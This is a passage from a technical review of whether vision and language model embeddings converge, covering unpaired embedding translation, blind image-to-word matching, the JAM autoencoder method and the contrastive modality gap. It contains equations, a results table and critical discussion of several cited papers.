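The final map is an average of successive rotations, so it is only approximately orthogonal. With about 26,000 unpaired texts per encoder, it matched 96–100% of 8,192 new texts correctly and ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This result is more informative than vec2vec's similar accuracy because a near-rotation can't reshape one space to fit the other.

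The fit is far from exact, though. After centring, the average cosine between a mapped embedding and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the encoders. At a cosine of 0.57, the map reproduces only about a third of the target's squared length ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$). Two encoders can differ this much and still allow nearly perfect matching among thousands of texts, because unrelated centred embeddings have cosines near zero.

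Unpaired methods also need more than the overall shape of each set. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test objectives that only make two distributions match. These objectives failed to pair individual items on real embeddings. The paper also shows that such objectives match only the covariances in the linear case.

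The covariance alone is not enough to determine a rotation. If the variance is different along each principal direction, we can match the directions between the two sets but not their signs, which leaves $2^d$ possible maps in $d$ dimensions. Without noise, a single matched pair would fix all the signs, provided it has a nonzero coordinate along every direction. In their experiments, matching 1% of the data was enough to pair individual items. Dar's method doesn't need matched pairs because it uses the similarities between clusters, which contain more information than the covariance.

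### Matching images to words by pattern alone

Text encoders receive the same kind of input, so their agreement doesn't tell us whether vision and language converge. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, test this more directly. They average a vision model's embeddings of the photos in each class, and a language model's embeddings of several phrases for each class. This gives one table of similarities between the image classes, $X$, and another between the text classes, $Y$. They then look for the assignment $\pi$ of texts to images under which the tables agree best:

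$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how much two entries differ, for example by their squared difference. The procedure learns only the assignment and uses no image-text pairs. It compares only similarities within each modality, so a gap or a rotation between the spaces can't affect it.

Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to find the best one. With DINOv2, the share of classes matched correctly reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but different photos. A random assignment gets 10% right on average. The patterns among coarse categories such as animals and vehicles are therefore similar enough in images and text to identify many of the categories without examples.

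Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added classes. They also chose the larger sets by looking for classes whose image and text similarities agree under the correct assignment. Their good results show that some sets of up to 40 classes can be matched well, but not that 40 arbitrary concepts would match. Part of the difficulty is computational. The method can't guarantee the best assignment for 100 classes, and its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. Even with unlimited computing time, symmetrical patterns and concepts that are hard to depict would remain a problem.

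Averaging the photos in each class also requires labels. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced the classes with clusters that an algorithm found, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos was 51.1%.

They also found that shuffling more captions steadily lowered the agreement between image and text similarities, which they take as a sign of alignment. But they report in a footnote that the results hold even for networks with random weights, which complicates the link to the platonic hypothesis. Photos of similar scenes have similar pixels and their captions share words, so untrained networks can preserve some of the common pattern. Evidence of convergence should therefore show how much training adds to this baseline.

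### Learning a map from image-caption pairs

Yoon and colleagues use paired data to connect a frozen vision model to a frozen language model. Their method, the Joint Autoencoder Modulator (JAM), trains one autoencoder for each model. Each autoencoder compresses its model's embeddings to 256 numbers and learns to reconstruct the originals, while another loss pulls the compressed embeddings of images and their captions together. JAM needs only 200 to 1,000 image-text pairs, but each pair must come with an altered caption.

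The standard contrastive loss does not use these altered captions. JAM's "spread" loss first separates both versions of a caption from captions of other images, then separates the correct version from the altered one. The table shows how often each method chose the correct caption over the altered one on new images, where chance is 50%. Except in the CLIP rows, the models are DINOv2 and Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters.

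| Method | Replaced detail | Added detail | Swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAM, standard contrastive loss | 65.1 | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| Linear map, spread loss | 86.0 | 91.9 | 63.3 |
| Nonlinear map, spread loss | 87.0 | 92.2 | 68.6 |
| JAM, spread loss | 88.0 | 95.7 | 80.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on the same data | 74.6 | 92.7 | 67.2 |

The linear map's results are the most informative for the hypothesis because the map has the least freedom to create a correspondence. It does almost as well as JAM when a detail is replaced, but much worse when two details are swapped, as in "a black dog and a white cat" versus "a white dog and a black cat". The frozen embeddings may contain the information needed to detect a swap in a form that a linear map can't align, or the map may need more examples to learn it.

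Some of the accuracy may not depend on the images. Models trained on altered captions can learn how such captions tend to be worded, which would be consistent with the large improvement on added details. Testing the trained language component without an image would measure this effect.

Yoon and colleagues find no consistent benefit from larger models. But with the spread loss, the larger models in their tables scored higher in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 7 points. Both DINOv2 and the language models were larger in these comparisons, so the effect of either can't be isolated, and nine comparisons on small test sets are weak evidence for or against a trend.

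JAM shows that a few hundred pairs are enough to build a useful common space, but it doesn't show that the two models had the same pattern beforehand. Training on the pairs and the altered captions determined which differences the autoencoders kept.

### Agreement from joint training

CLIP's loss rewards agreement between its image and text encoders, so their agreement is only weak evidence that vision and language converge without paired data. The experiments with DINOv2 and a language model are more relevant, though their scores are modest.

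Blind matching gives some idea of what paired training adds. DINOv2 was the easiest vision model to match when there were ten broad classes, but CLIP did better in most tests with larger sets of classes. Training on captions seems to help with finer categories, though it apparently isn't needed for coarse ones. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

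Jointly trained models can also converge with one another, gap included. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares three pairs of independently trained contrastive models on photographs of cats and dogs. An orthogonal map $Q$ fitted only to their image embeddings also aligned their text embeddings, whose cosines rose from near chance to close to the ideal reference. If $Q$ carries one model's image mean to the other's and does the same for the text means, it must also carry one gap vector to the other:

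$$Q\,(m_I - m_T) = Qm_I - Qm_T \approx m_I' - m_T'$$

To the extent that this holds, the gap is part of the pattern the two models share and a regular outcome of contrastive training. It still doesn't show whether vision and language would agree without training on image-text pairs.

The same caution applies to methods that rely on a constant gap, such as TextME. Hong and colleagues found that TextME kept from 43.9% of the original encoders' performance at finding molecules to 104.6% at classifying 3D objects. It tended to keep more when the gap was more consistently at right angles to content. Every encoder had already learned from pairs of text and its own modality, so TextME uses agreement that this training produced.

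### How missing information limits both

Captions leave out much of what images show. Suppose an image embedding has a part $a$ for what the caption mentions and a part $b$, at right angles to it, for everything else. The caption's embedding contains only $a$. Even without a gap, their cosine is

$$\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}}$$

If the two parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.71. This is a limit on alignment inside a dual encoder such as CLIP.

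The part $b$ also limits agreement between separate models. Photos of a dog on a beach and a dog on a sofa may both have the caption "a dog". The images then differ in $b$ but their captions do not, and no rigid motion can remove that disagreement. Huh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other senses, noting that touch could reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

The consequences differ because only joint training trains the image encoder to discard what captions omit. This could explain why CLIP's image encoder aligns better with language models than other vision models do, though this is an inference. CLIP still can't discard everything in $b$, because captions vary in what they mention.

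Experiments have tested each limit separately. Schrodi and colleagues reduced the gap in their models by training on fuller captions. In experiments by Huh and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues, longer test captions increased agreement between separately trained models, up to a point.

The claim that one cause limits both is therefore an inference from separate measurements. It is most convincing for the differences between individual images and their captions, which follow directly from missing information. The link to the distance between the means is less direct, because temperature and the encoders' initialization also affect it. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show how much the captions omit or whether separate models would agree. To test the connection, one could write captions at several levels of detail for the same images, train a dual encoder on each version, and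 measure both its gap and the agreement between separately trained vision and language models on those captions.
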